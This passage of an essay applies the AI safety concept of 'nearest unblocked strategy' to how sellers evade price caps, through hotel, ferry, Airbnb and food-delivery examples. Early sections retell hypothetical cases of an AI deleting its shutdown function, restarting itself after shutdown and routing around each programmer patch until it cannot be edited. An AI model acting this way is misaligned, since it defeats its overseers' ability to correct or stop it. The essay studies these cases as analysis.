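# Nearest unblocked strategy as a model of how price setters evade constraints

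## The idea and how to test it on prices

Nearest unblocked strategy is a term from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. It describes what can happen when someone forbids a bad behaviour but leaves in place the goal that produced it. Whatever is pursuing the goal moves to the most similar behaviour that is still allowed. The standard account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, edited the article, according to Arbital's *By Editor*.

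Price regulation looks like a natural place to find the pattern outside AI. When a government caps a headline price (the main advertised price, excluding added fees), the seller still wants the money, and so adds fees, shrinks portions or slows the service. Recovering lost income through something the restriction does not cover is called displacement. We would expect some displacement without any theory of AI, so the AI idea is useful here only if it makes a narrower prediction, that the seller moves to a neighbouring practice and, if that is banned, to the next one along.

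### A loop of patches

An optimiser is anything that searches among options for the one that scores best on a goal. It may be a firm, a statistical model fitted to data, or a trained AI system. Its option set is all the actions it can take or think of at a given time. U is the function that scores the options, and X is the option with the highest score. People dislike X, so they add a penalty P, which takes points off everything its wording covers, and they believe the wording covers all of X. The optimiser then looks for the best score after the penalty. Yudkowsky claims that the new winner, X′, may well be the option most like X that does not trigger P.

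The penalty is a patch, meaning a rule or penalty that someone adds to exclude one observed bad behaviour while the goal stays the same. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives the example of a programmer who writes a shutdown function into an AI. The AI deletes the function because it would achieve less of its goal if it were switched off. When the programmer penalises deletion, the AI leaves the function alone and writes another that restarts the AI after a shutdown. The programmer then penalises running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate program to carry on the work while it is technically off. A problem is patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still have a solution.

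Yudkowsky's main example begins with programmers who give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers add computing power, and the AI's options expand to include giving people heroin, which scores very well. The programmers catch the plan in time and deduct 100 points for any event that counts as the AI administering heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the current schedule of prohibited substances, and it starts work on a new drug that is not on the schedule. When they extend the penalty to all psychoactive drugs, the AI plans to have an outside machine inject people, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin of their own accord. After the programmers penalise persuasion, it returns to helping with the garbage and the problem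 appears to be solved. Later it becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Yudkowsky describes the process in numbered rounds. In round i, people object to Xᵢ, the best attainable option under the goal Uᵢ. They add a patch Pᵢ, which turns the goal into Uᵢ₊₁, and the optimiser settles on something that looks acceptable. The problem returns when the option set next expands, because the new optimum Xᵢ₊₁ is very similar to Xᵢ, with the smallest adjustment that escapes Pᵢ. A patch can therefore seem successful for quite a while. This timing matters for prices because a hotel might comply honestly with a rate cap until the day its booking software gains a field for extra charges.

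### Three preconditions and a capped hotel

Yudkowsky expects a nearest unblocked strategy to appear only when three preconditions hold. We can test them on a hypothetical hotel that charged $130 a night, everything included, until the city capped advertised room rates at $100.

The optimiser has to choose actions for their consequences, or at least search in such a way that its reason for choosing X is also a reason to choose something like X. The hotel charged $130 because that price brought in money. A compulsory charge at checkout also brings in money, so the hotel has the same reason to add one. If the city instead capped the rate at a municipal hostel, whose manager follows a fixed tariff and gains nothing from a surplus, the manager would have no incentive to look for a way around it.

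The search must also run over a rich domain. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* defines this as a search space that is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies in it, and whose known mechanics do not let us easily rule an outcome out. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because it has only nine squares and anyone who forbids the centre can check that no other square serves the same purpose. A real chess match is rich, because a player can win by means that are not chess moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives examples such as bribing the opponent with candy and switching pieces while the opponent looks away. Hotel-keeping is much closer to the chess match. The owner can charge for towels, parking or early arrival, stop daily cleaning, insist on three-night stays, or sell rooms only to members of a club with a joining fee, and no official who drafts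 a rate cap will think of every such option. Sellers of some other goods have far fewer ways around a cap. A litre of standard petrol, for example, is hard to make worse, and there are few places on the receipt to add a charge.

The last precondition is that nobody has an exact statement of what they want. A chess program needs no endless patching because its programmers can say exactly which final positions count as won, even though players cannot list every winning move. Patches go wrong even in chess when the measure of good play is faulty. Yudkowsky imagines an early program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. In the hotel's case, the city wanted affordable rooms of a decent standard, but its cap covers one number on a website. One rule would be enough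 if officials could define "affordable room of a decent standard" in full, accounting for every possible fee and cut in service. Yudkowsky compares this kind of phrase to "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but describes an extremely complicated region in the space of possible molecules.

The hotel satisfies all three, but it meets the third slightly differently from the AI. The AI's programmers wrote its goal incorrectly, while the city never wrote the hotel's goal at all. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes a remedy that is much less useful because of this difference. In the post's example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its programmers forbid breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid blue, then red, and eventually black with cloisonné enamel. The post suggests having the robot work out what the patches have in common, so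 that it stops breaking vases altogether. One commenter finds the set-up unrealistic, since a child whose grandfather yells at him over a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others. (A reply apparently from the post's author calls it an old post that the writer no longer really agrees with.) This dispute doesn't matter for the hotel, because its manager immediately understands that the city wanted cheaper rooms. She adds the checkout charge anyway, since knowing a rule's purpose doesn't give her a reason to share it.

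### Two readings of "nearest"

Writers on the subject use "nearest" in two senses. An earlier wording of Yudkowsky's article, which survives on the forum LessWrong, stresses rank. The AI has no hidden taste for the bad feature of X; people have blocked the solutions it ranked highest, and the next one down the ranking takes their place. The post about vases stresses resemblance instead: the AI picks a strategy as close as possible to the banned one and very similar in form. In symbols, with d(a, X) for the distance between an option a and the banned optimum:

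- next-best score: X′ is the permitted option a with the highest U(a);
- most similar action: X′ is the permitted option a with the smallest d(a, X).

Neither text defines d, so anyone applying the idea to prices has to choose a definition. A workable choice for the hotel is the change in the guest's bill, in dollars, plus the value the guest puts on any change in the stay. Suppose the hotel fills every room and each occupied night costs it $80. All the figures are invented.

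| Option | Calculation of profit | Profit per night | Distance from the old offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise $130, everything included (banned) | 130 − 80 | $50 | 0 |
| Advertise $100, add a compulsory $25 charge at checkout | 125 − 80 − 10 for handling complaints | $35 | 5 |
| Advertise $100, change nothing else | 100 − 80 | $20 | 30 |
| Advertise $100, cut cleaning and the night desk | 100 − 62 | $38 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
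| Sell the room only with a theatre ticket, as a $190 package that the cap does not cover | 190 − 80 − 68 | $42 | 60 + 60 = 120 |

The package has the next-best score, but the checkout charge is the most similar action. An inspector who expects the hotel to choose the most similar action will check its bills for a new fee, find none, and report that the cap is working. The two readings also imply different recoveries. Plain compliance costs the hotel $30 a night, of which the checkout charge recovers $15 and the package $22, so the offset rate (the share of the lost income that the seller recovers elsewhere) is 50% with the charge and 73% with the package.

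The prediction depends on how distance is measured. If it is measured in altered lines on the price list instead of dollars, plain compliance changes one line and the checkout charge changes two. Compliance is then the "nearest" option, and the similarity reading predicts no displacement. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing what a seller did can make almost any response look near, so the measure has to be chosen first.

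Yudkowsky's wording joins the two senses by suggesting that the next-best option may be the most similar one. Whether this conjecture holds depends on the shape of the option set. If profit never changes by more than L dollars per unit of distance, an option at distance δ from X earns at least U(X) − Lδ, so a close neighbour of the best option is nearly as profitable. The post about vases relies on a similar assumption in its argument that the AI was attempting the banned behaviour because it scored well, so other high-scoring behaviours probably lie close to it. A commenter there says explicitly that nearby actions get similar values if the function from actions to rewards is fairly smooth.

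Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that the two readings agree, since a distant option might still score slightly higher. They are certain to agree if profit also falls steadily with distance from X. The hotel's profits meet neither condition. They drop by $15 within the first five units, because guests complain about the checkout charge, and they rise again far away at the package. If complaints cost less than $3 a night, the checkout charge would earn more than $42 and be the choice under both readings. How much guests complain will depend partly on the charge's salience, or how fully they took it into account when they booked.

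Local search can make the readings agree even when profits are bumpy. An optimiser that tries only small changes to its current action, and keeps those that improve its score, never evaluates the theatre package. A manager who considers only offers within 40 units of the old one has two to compare, and she chooses the checkout charge at $35 over plain compliance at $20. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also takes small steps, but it takes them in the network's internal parameters, where a small change can sometimes produce a very different action.

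A law differs from an edit to a utility function because its penalty may not be applied. In Yudkowsky's story, the deduction of 100 points applies every time. A hotel that ignores the cap pays a fine F with some probability q, so the banned option is still worth 50 − qF. It remains the hotel's best choice until the expected fine passes $8 a night, when the package becomes the better option.

*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay that defends constraints on AI, draws a hopeful conclusion from this kind of arithmetic. It argues that people don't have to make a loophole impossible, only unattractive enough that other paths become preferable. The preferred path need not be the intended one, so long as it is not lethal. A regulator might likewise tolerate a mild form of displacement. To get plain compliance from the hotel, however, the city would have to know about all three alternatives and add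 costs of more than $15 a night to the checkout charge, more than $18 to the service cuts and more than $22 to the package. The essay's argument works best in a narrow domain, but the second precondition is that the domain is not narrow.

### People, algorithms and the choice of design

Yudkowsky points to human behaviour as evidence. He writes in Arbital that when economic actors expect no legal or social penalty for obeying the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit, banning a high-yield strategy very often leads them to a similar one that barely evades the wording. He cites no cases to support "very often", so the claim still needs checking. The prediction also depends on actors expecting no penalty, so it does not apply if the hotel's lawyers expect a court to treat the checkout charge as part of the room rate.

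He warns before the remark that humans who obey the law make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. Finding checkout charges at a thousand hotels would therefore be weak evidence of how a trained AI system behaves under a penalty. An argument about maximisers also can't establish what a hotel will do, since its manager may worry about coverage in the local newspaper or spend her time lobbying against the cap.

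Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on the article. He thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises X while an ad hoc penalty rules out some bad solutions, because the plan "looks totally doomed". In his view, people who cannot explicitly define what they want need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. He took the article as an argument against certain designs, and was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will be consequentialists, or will maximise anything over a rich space. He expected that such systems would. Christiano had hopes for approval agents, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise once someone spelled out the architecture.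 Yudkowsky also promised to edit the article to say that the problem comes from consequentialism or bounded maximising in a rich domain where nobody can write the values down precisely.

Whether or not the objection holds for AI, it has little force against price regulation. Christiano was addressing people who choose what to build, but the city did not design the hotel and cannot give it a new goal without buying it. Regulators already deal with firms that maximise profit by any means not prohibited, and they can do little except prohibit more means.

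They have some choice in how to write the exceptions. For AI, Yudkowsky advises listing the strategies a system may use, instead of allowing everything except a list of bad ones. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains how tight such a list should be. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a class and 4, 14 and 28 do not. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these examples but admits numbers in the billions, while "odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and admits only nine. A conservative system looks for a fairly simple rule that admits as little as possible, and it can refer any step outside the rule to a person to check.

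For the hotel, this would mean a closed list of lawful charges and products, with city approval required for anything new. The list would exclude the checkout charge and the theatre package even if nobody had foreseen them. The hotel could still cut cleaning and the night desk, because a $100 room would be on the list however poor the service. The approach has the same weakness in AI, where a strong enough optimiser may find dangerous cases inside the approved class.

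### Four questions to ask of a case

1. Did the optimiser move? If the price falls to the cap and fees, quality and product stay as they were, the idea has failed in that case. Fees also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with caps, so the useful evidence compares restricted sellers with similar sellers that faced no restriction.

2. Was the move the closest one allowed? The score reading needs the profits of options that the seller turned down, and outsiders rarely have them. Similarity is easier to judge from public facts, given a distance that somebody fixed beforehand.

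3. Did a further patch bring a further move? A single substitution is ordinary displacement, and the drugs story is about a sequence. A case in which regulators closed the first loophole and someone recorded what came next is worth more than several in which they stopped after one rule.

4. Did people or a learned process find it? A learned optimiser is a system whose behaviour comes from fitting or training on data or rewards, not from a manager's decision. A fee that a manager proposes in a meeting only confirms what Yudkowsky said about people and the letter of the law. A pricing model that recovers a forbidden price from its data with no instruction to do so is closer to his original claim, as are language models that researchers train while closing their exploits. There is an older candidate too. In the comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reader brings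 up Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. There the patch was a change in the rules of the game, and by the reader's account Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the rules still allowed, several times over.

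## What economics predicts when part of a price is capped

When a government removes one of a seller's charges, economists predict the offset rate from how much competition the seller faces and how fully buyers noticed the charge. The predicted rate is usually between zero and 100%. It does not depend on how closely the replacement resembles the old charge.

### Banning a fee

Take the only ferry to an island, with invented figures. Carrying one passenger costs the company $20. It advertises a price p and adds a booking fee f at the last step of the checkout. Salience, s, runs from 0, if passengers ignore the fee, to 1, if they count all of it. Each day 100 − p − s·f people travel, so the daily profit is

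(p + f − 20) × (100 − p − s·f).

For a given fee, the most profitable price is

p = (120 − (1 + s)f) / 2.

Suppose the fee is $20 and a regulator bans it. If passengers took the whole fee into account, the company raises its price from $40 to $60. The total stays at $60, the same 40 people travel, and profit stays at $1,600. If passengers ignored the fee, the price rises only from $50 to $60, so the total falls from $70 to $60. Ten people stop travelling. The trip was worth between $50 and $60 to them, and they had been paying $70 without realising. Profit falls from $2,500 to $1,600.

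The offset rate per ticket is therefore 100% for the visible fee and 50% for the invisible one, or (1 + s)/2 in general. The share of lost profit recovered can be much lower. If the company had kept its price at $50 after losing the invisible fee, its profit would have been $1,500, so the $10 increase recovers only $100 of the $1,000 lost. The two measures agreed for the hotel in the previous section because it filled every room whatever it charged. A study that measures only prices can overstate how much of its lost profit a seller recovered.

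Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *A Simple Framework for Estimating Consumer Benefits from Regulating Hidden Fees*, give a formula that also covers markets with several sellers:

offset rate = ρ + (1 − ρ)s.

Here ρ is the pass-through rate, the fraction of a cost increase that firms add to their prices. Losing a fee that nobody noticed affects the firm like a rise in costs, so it adds the fraction ρ of the fee to its advertised price. If everybody noticed the fee, the firm can add the full amount, because buyers already counted it as part of the price. With one seller and the ferry's demand, ρ is ½ and the formula reduces to (1 + s)/2. With n identical firms that each choose how much to sell, the same demand gives ρ = n/(n + 1).

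| Sellers | Pass-through rate | Offset if nobody notices the fee | Offset if buyers count half of it | Offset if buyers count all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Four | 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Perfect competition | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Perfectly competitive firms, in the bottom row, have no spare profit to absorb the loss of fee income because they had already used that income to lower their advertised prices. This may look odd, since we tend to expect competition to protect buyers. Displacement is close to absent only if both ρ and s are close to zero, as they seem to have been for penalty fees on US credit cards.

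Airlines are near the other end. Agarwal and colleagues compared 65 quarters of American air fares with the cost of jet fuel and, after allowing for trends over time, estimated pass-through at between 0.84 and 1.00. These estimates are rough because they rest only on a correlation between two national averages, but they imply that a ban on baggage fees would lead to an offset of at least 84%, even if no passenger had ever noticed the fees. The Cato Institute (2023) was similarly pessimistic about the Biden administration's campaign against "junk fees", arguing that the total price consumers face would stay essentially unchanged. The formula predicts this for a fiercely competitive market or for fees that everyone already sees, but not for the ferry with the invisible fee.

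A regulator could also leave the fee alone and make the company display it. If s goes from 0 to 1 while the fee stays at $20, the best advertised price falls from $50 to $40 and the passenger pays $60 in total, exactly as under the ban. Disclosure has an advantage over the ban if the rule covers every compulsory charge, because the company then gains nothing by inventing another one. New York City has proposed such a rule for hotels, and Neale Mahoney, one of the economists behind the formula, expects large savings from it (*NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*).

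### Capping the visible price

Suppose the regulator caps the advertised price instead. The cap can push income into the less visible fee only if something had been holding the fee down. Otherwise the company would already have raised the fee as far as it could. If buyers count only half of a fee, for example, the company can cut its price by 50 cents, add a dollar to the fee, keep every customer and earn 50 cents more from each. It would keep doing so until the fee reached the highest level it could charge.

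That could simply be the trouble of running it. Suppose that charging any booking fee costs the ferry company $500 a day in billing and complaints, that passengers take only half the fee into account, and that the fee can be at most $20. Before the cap, the company makes a daily profit of $1,600 without a fee and would make $1,525 with one, so it doesn't charge one. Then the regulator caps the ticket price at $40. Profit without a fee falls to $1,200, but a $20 fee raises it to $1,500, so the company introduces one.

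The passenger now pays $40 plus a $20 fee, the same $60 as before, so the cap saves existing passengers nothing. Ten more people travel because they count only half the fee and think the trip costs $50. The trip is worth less than $60 to each of them, so they lose by buying it.

Bar-Gill (2015), in *Price Caps in Multi-Price Markets*, studies the same problem with a base price, such as a monthly phone tariff, and a charge for use, such as roaming. A monopolist whose base price is capped raises the charge for use. If buyers underestimate that charge, the cap can do harm. In a competitive market with such buyers, a mild cap on the charge for use raises total welfare, even though sellers raise the base price in response. The model gives sellers a small, fixed set of charges, and Bar-Gill warns that caps would work less well where sellers can easily "invent" new ones that buyers misjudge in the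 same way, which the AI literature would call an expanding option set.

### How much do buyers overlook?

These predictions depend heavily on s, and the best evidence that it is below 1 comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on several million StubHub users. Those who saw the fees only at the end of the checkout spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase than those who saw the full price from the start.

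When StubHub showed fees upfront, people bought fewer tickets and chose cheaper, lower-quality ones. The change in quality accounted for at least 28% of the fall in revenue. The ferry model leaves this out because it has only one kind of ticket. The experiment is strong evidence about buyers, but it changed how StubHub displayed its fees, not whether it could charge them, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a banned fee the site would recover. Blake and colleagues also found one response by sellers, who listed better tickets when fees were harder to see.

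Airbnb provides better evidence of what sellers do. In January 2019, after pressure from the European Commission, the company began showing people searching from the EU a total price that included the cleaning fee. Users in the United States still saw the extra charges later in the booking. *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2024) compared London listings in areas popular with EU travellers with listings elsewhere in the city. Cleaning fees in the areas popular with EU travellers were about £0.60 to £0.70 lower than they would otherwise have been, or 2% of an average fee of roughly £34. A second comparison, between London and New York, found a reduction of about 4%. We would expect a fee to fall when it becomes more visible. The 2% estimate probably understates the effect, since both groups of London listings had plenty of EU guests.

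Nightly prices changed by more. Some listings looked cheaper relative to their neighbours once the site displayed totals, often because their hosts charged no cleaning fee. The nightly prices of those listings rose by about £8, or 6%, compared with the rest. Tran and colleagues propose that these hosts had been setting their prices based on their neighbours' nightly rates, and realised that they were cheap when they could see their neighbours' totals. A news item from UNLV, a university in Nevada, instead describes hosts as raising their rates to compensate for the new transparency. That sounds like displacement, but a host with no cleaning fee had no fee income to recover.

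So a price can rise after a restriction even if the seller has not evaded it. The study also gives a reason not to assume that every price setter already knows its options and chooses the best one, because some of these hosts seem to have overlooked fees much as the guests did.

### Lower quality instead of a higher price

A seller under a cap can also protect its profit by spending less on each customer. In the ferry example, suppose there is no fee and the owner also chooses a level of quality q, which covers things like cleaning, seating and punctuality. Each unit of q is worth $10 to every passenger, so 100 − p + 10q people travel. Carrying each of them costs 20 + q²/2 dollars, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a cap, the owner makes the most profit at p = 135 and q = 10, where 65 people travel and the company makes $65 on each.

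A cap of $115 makes each passenger less profitable, and so makes it less worthwhile to attract passengers with good service. The owner sets quality where the cost of improving it slightly for everyone on board equals the profit from the extra people it would bring in:

q × (10q − 15) = 10 × (95 − q²/2).

The solution is about 8.5. The company saves about $14 in costs per passenger, recovering roughly 70% of the $20 it lost on the price.

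Buyers still gain from the cap, because each loses about $15 worth of quality but saves $20. Nearly 70 people travel instead of 65, and the total value that passengers get beyond what they pay rises from about $2,110 a day to $2,430. An inspector who found dirtier seats could correctly infer that the owner had reacted to the cap, but not that the cap had failed. In this example, buyers keep gaining until the regulator lowers the cap to about $37, when quality is below 2. A real company that had to pay for a boat might leave the route well before the cap got that low.

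There is still a loss. At the capped price, one more unit of quality would cost about $8.50 per passenger and be worth $10 to each of them, but the owner has no way to charge for it. In general, a monopoly with a regulated price supplies less quality than would be best for society. This result goes back to a footnote in Spence (1975), *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, and Beil, Kaserman and Ford (1995) restate it in *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation*. A regulator might also set a quality standard, but Spence points out that it can't learn from prices how much quality matters to the customers who would buy anyway. The ferry owner watches the people who are undecided about the trip, and they may care far less about punctuality than the commuters who have no choice. To set the right standard, the regulator needs to know the average value of quality across all passengers.

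Quality on the ferry stops falling at 8.5 because poor service drives people away. Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, consider competitive markets in which poor quality can make people buy more. For example, if the price of fresh produce per ounce is capped, shops save money by sorting and chilling the produce less, so a larger share of what people buy is inedible. A household determined to eat 80 ounces a week has to buy 100 ounces when four-fifths is edible, and 160 when only half is.

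They warn that ceilings can cause "death spirals" of falling quality, which would not happen under a tax or a direct rule on quality. Normally a rising price ends a shortage because people buy less. If the price can't rise and quality falls instead, a household like this one wants even more ounces. Supplying those extra ounces raises the cost per ounce, and shops can't pass that on to buyers, so they have a reason to cut quality again. Producers may gain from the ceiling because they sell more. The spiral requires buyers who barely reduce what they eat as the real cost of edible food rises, and the evidence for it is a theoretical model and some well-chosen anecdotes. In one of these, Japanese doctors whose fee per visit was capped told patients to come back more often, and often split one injection across two appointments.

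Another of their anecdotes, from the economist and wartime price regulator John Kenneth Galbraith, comes very close to a nearest unblocked strategy. During the Second World War, candy manufacturers responded to price controls by making their bars smaller. Regulators had hoped to prevent this by basing the ceiling on the weight printed on the wrapper. But the bars had always been heavier than the printed weight, so manufacturers could shrink them and still comply.

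Price regulation does not always lower quality. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) analyses a monopolist whose customers have different tastes, and finds that a maximum price lowers the quality offered to people who would pay a lot for it but raises the quality offered to people who would pay little. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, found that among American telephone companies between 1991 and 2002, price regulation and profit-sharing schemes were associated with quicker installation, fewer fault reports and happier customers, but also with more broken installation commitments and slower repairs. The usual alternative for these companies was an older form of regulation, so the comparison can't show what a cap does to a seller that was previously free to set its own prices.

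In *The dark side of price cap regulation*, Engel and Heine (2017) deliberately excluded displacement from their laboratory experiment, although a laboratory would be a good place to isolate it. Students played a regulator and a monopolist, the product stayed the same, and the monopolist could choose only a price at or below the cap. The regulators set caps that were too generous, even when they knew as much about demand as the firm did. This helps explain why a cap might be loose, but the experiment couldn't test displacement because the monopolist had no way to add fees or cut quality.

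### The most profitable substitute need not be the nearest

AI researchers have a similar result about neglected quality. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses more of a limited resource that all the attributes share. The system can therefore keep improving its score by reducing the attributes the goal omits. If it settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible level. They also prove the conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off.

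The ferry owner stops far short of that because quality still brings in passengers. If people couldn't judge the service before they bought a ticket, and never came back, demand would be 100 − p however much the owner spent on quality, and q would fall to zero with or without a cap. The theorem fits qualities that buyers don't reward at all, while a price cap mostly affects those they reward too little.

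Neither model measures similarity, though the best-scoring option is sometimes similar to the banned one. Suppose the ban on the ferry's hidden $20 booking fee covers only charges with that name. The company could introduce a $20 "harbour charge" that passengers overlook just as completely, and go back to making $2,500 a day before any extra costs. Raising the advertised price would bring in $1,600, so the company will choose the harbour charge as long as it costs less than $900 a day in complaints and legal risk. This closely matches the pattern Yudkowsky describes, and for the reason he gives, because the new fee has the same low salience that made the old one profitable. If the cost goes above $900, the company gives up on hidden fees and raises its advertised price.

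In economic models, a price setter can also make several small changes at once. A ferry owner who can add a fee and cut quality will usually do some of both, and then there is no single X′ whose distance from the old practice we could measure.

The pass-through rate and the salience in the economic account have to come from evidence gathered before the restriction, as the measure of distance does. For credit cards, Agarwal and colleagues used evidence from before the law, although the outcome was already known when they did the calculation.

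## Food delivery apps under commission caps and pay floors

Food delivery apps charge restaurants a commission, which is a percentage of the price of the food, and charge customers delivery and service fees. In early 2020 the big American apps, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Grubhub, charged restaurants as much as 30%, or $9 on a $30 order. When the pandemic emptied dining rooms, cities began to cap the commission, but the apps could still charge customers more.

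San Francisco was the first to cap commissions, at 15%, on 13 April 2020. Seattle and Washington, D.C. followed at the same rate within a month. The three caps were to last only until stay-at-home orders ended or restaurants could seat diners again, according to ITIF's *Price Controls Food Delivery Apps Don't Make Sense* (2020), a think-tank article opposing the caps. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments, representing about 60 million people, had a cap. Most set it at 15%, and the others ranged from 10% to 20%. Seattle and Portland later made their caps permanent. San Francisco did too, but later reversed that decision.

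Researchers disagree about which restaurants the caps covered. *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Wang, 2024) describes the caps as applying to independent restaurants but not to chains. Sullivan reviewed news reports for *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (2024) and found that only 19% of the caps introduced before 2022 exempted chains. This disagreement affects how to interpret Li and Wang's main result.

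### Higher fees and lower placement

Li and Wang compared restaurants in 14 places that introduced caps between April and July 2020 with restaurants in 54 places that did so later. Later adopters make a better comparison than cities that never introduced a cap, which probably differ in other ways too. The data run from March to September 2020. Li and Wang measured orders by using phone locations to count restaurant visits of under 20 minutes, which include visits by both couriers and customers collecting their own food. They estimated sales from Visa card payments. Each week they also downloaded each city's restaurant listing page from one of the three large apps.

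After a cap, the average delivery fee on those pages rose by about $0.42 and the estimated delivery time by about a minute. Independent restaurants on the apps lost 2.5% of their takeout orders and 3.9% of their sales after commission, while chains gained 4.5% in both. Independents' share of the restaurants on a city's page fell by 1.3 percentage points. The share of restaurants from outside the city, already about 60%, rose by 3.5 points as the app listed more restaurants from places without a cap.

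A restaurant pays its commission partly for a place on that page. Diners can't order from a restaurant they never see, so poorer placement lowers the quality of the service the restaurant gets, as dirtier seats do for a ferry passenger. The restaurant, like the passenger, has also become less profitable to serve, which gives the app the same reason as the ferry owner to let quality fall. Where a 15% cap exempts chains, a $30 order brings the app $4.50 from an independent restaurant and $9 from a chain.

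The harm to independents is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Their sales through the apps fell by 2%, but they kept more of each sale, so their income from the apps after commission rose by about 4%. Sales of food that customers ordered directly from them and collected fell by 2.9%. Li and Wang's explanation is that people who no longer noticed a restaurant in the app also stopped going to it in person. Overall, takeout income fell by 1.4%, and in closely matched restaurants the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the 3.9% fall therefore seems to come from eat-in sales, which in 2020 depended heavily on local pandemic rules. However, Li and Wang's findings held when they matched restaurants on local case numbers and on how much people were staying at home.

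Li and Wang also estimate how much the apps recovered. Independents had accounted for about 60% of sales, so halving their rate would have cut total commission by 30% if nothing else had changed. It actually fell by 17.9%, which implies an offset rate of about 40% before counting the higher delivery fees. Li and Wang attribute the recovery to the apps' responses, but very little of it can have come from promoting chains. Commission from chains rose by only 2.3%, which accounts for about one of the 12 percentage points recovered. The other 11 arose because commission from independents fell by 26.4% instead of 50%, and steering customers to chains would have made that fall larger. More likely, the average rate independents paid did not halve.

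### Where a second study agrees

Sullivan studied the same caps using emailed receipts from January 2020 to May 2021. Receipts include charges that are not part of the delivery fee listed on a city page. DoorDash, for example, added a $2.50 "Chicago Fee" to each order in Chicago after the city capped commissions, and Grubhub charged an extra $1 in California. The fee and order figures below come from a later paper in the same project, *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025).

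| After a cap | Li and Wang | Sullivan |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fees | Delivery fee up $0.42 | All fees up 28% at DoorDash and 7% at Uber Eats |
| Orders through the apps | Down 6.8% | Down 6% |
| Orders placed directly with restaurants | Collected takeout sales down 2.9% at independents | Up 4.5% at all restaurants |
| Restaurant listings on the apps | Not measured | Up 8.8% |

Both studies find that customers paid higher fees and ordered less through the apps. Their findings on restaurants differ. According to Sullivan, restaurants gain from the caps because their commissions fall and some customers switch to ordering directly.

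Part of the disagreement may come from which restaurants were sampled. Li and Wang left out restaurants that joined an app during their study, so if an independent lost orders to a newcomer on the same page, they counted the loss but not the newcomer's gain. Sullivan's listings suggest there were many newcomers. His model leaves out how the apps rank restaurants, so it would not directly capture a fall in placement. He also found little difference in waiting times between places with and without caps.

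If most caps also covered chains, apps in those cities gained no extra commission by showing a chain instead of an independent restaurant, and Li and Wang's explanation for the chains' success is much weaker. Their finding about restaurants outside the city would still hold, because those restaurants paid the full rate.

Sullivan estimated the effect on everyone's income with a model in which apps set commissions and fees, restaurants decide which apps to join and what to charge, and customers decide where and how to order. He fitted it to data from 14 large metropolitan areas and simulated each area with and without a 15% cap. In the simulations, the cap raises the average customer fee by $4.69, but restaurants respond to the lower commission by cutting their prices on the apps by $4.10, so the customer's bill rises by only $0.59. Halving the commission on the average order, which was just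 under $30, costs an app about $4.50, so the higher fee recovers roughly all of the lost commission on each order the app keeps. In the data, though, restaurants cut their prices by only about 6%, compared with 15% in the simulation, so customers may have fared worse than the model implies.

The previous section's formula predicts a higher offset rate where competition is stronger. Sullivan's estimates are imprecise but consistent with this prediction, since apps raised their fees by less in places they had dominated.

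Measured by the change in the customer's bill, as proposed for the hotel, the new fee was very close to the old pricing, with a shift of $0.59. A restaurant owner might say that some other charge to restaurants would have been a closer substitute for the commission than a charge to diners. Both views are reasonable, but only the change in the bill was chosen as a measure beforehand.

Sullivan also simulates a second patch, which keeps the 15% cap and stops apps from raising customer fees by more than $1. More restaurants join and customers order more, but about half of restaurants earn less because their direct customers move to the apps. The simulated apps can't degrade the service or add another charge, so the simulation estimates who would gain if the patch worked but doesn't test whether it would. Sullivan warns that real apps might leave or change their business model.

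### New York's pay floor and the tip prompt

New York City offers a real example of a second patch, although its first rule applied to a cost instead of a price. In December 2023 the city began enforcing minimum pay for app couriers. Their average pay rose from $5.05 to $21.04 an hour, according to the *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Like a commission cap, a pay floor makes each order less profitable for the app.

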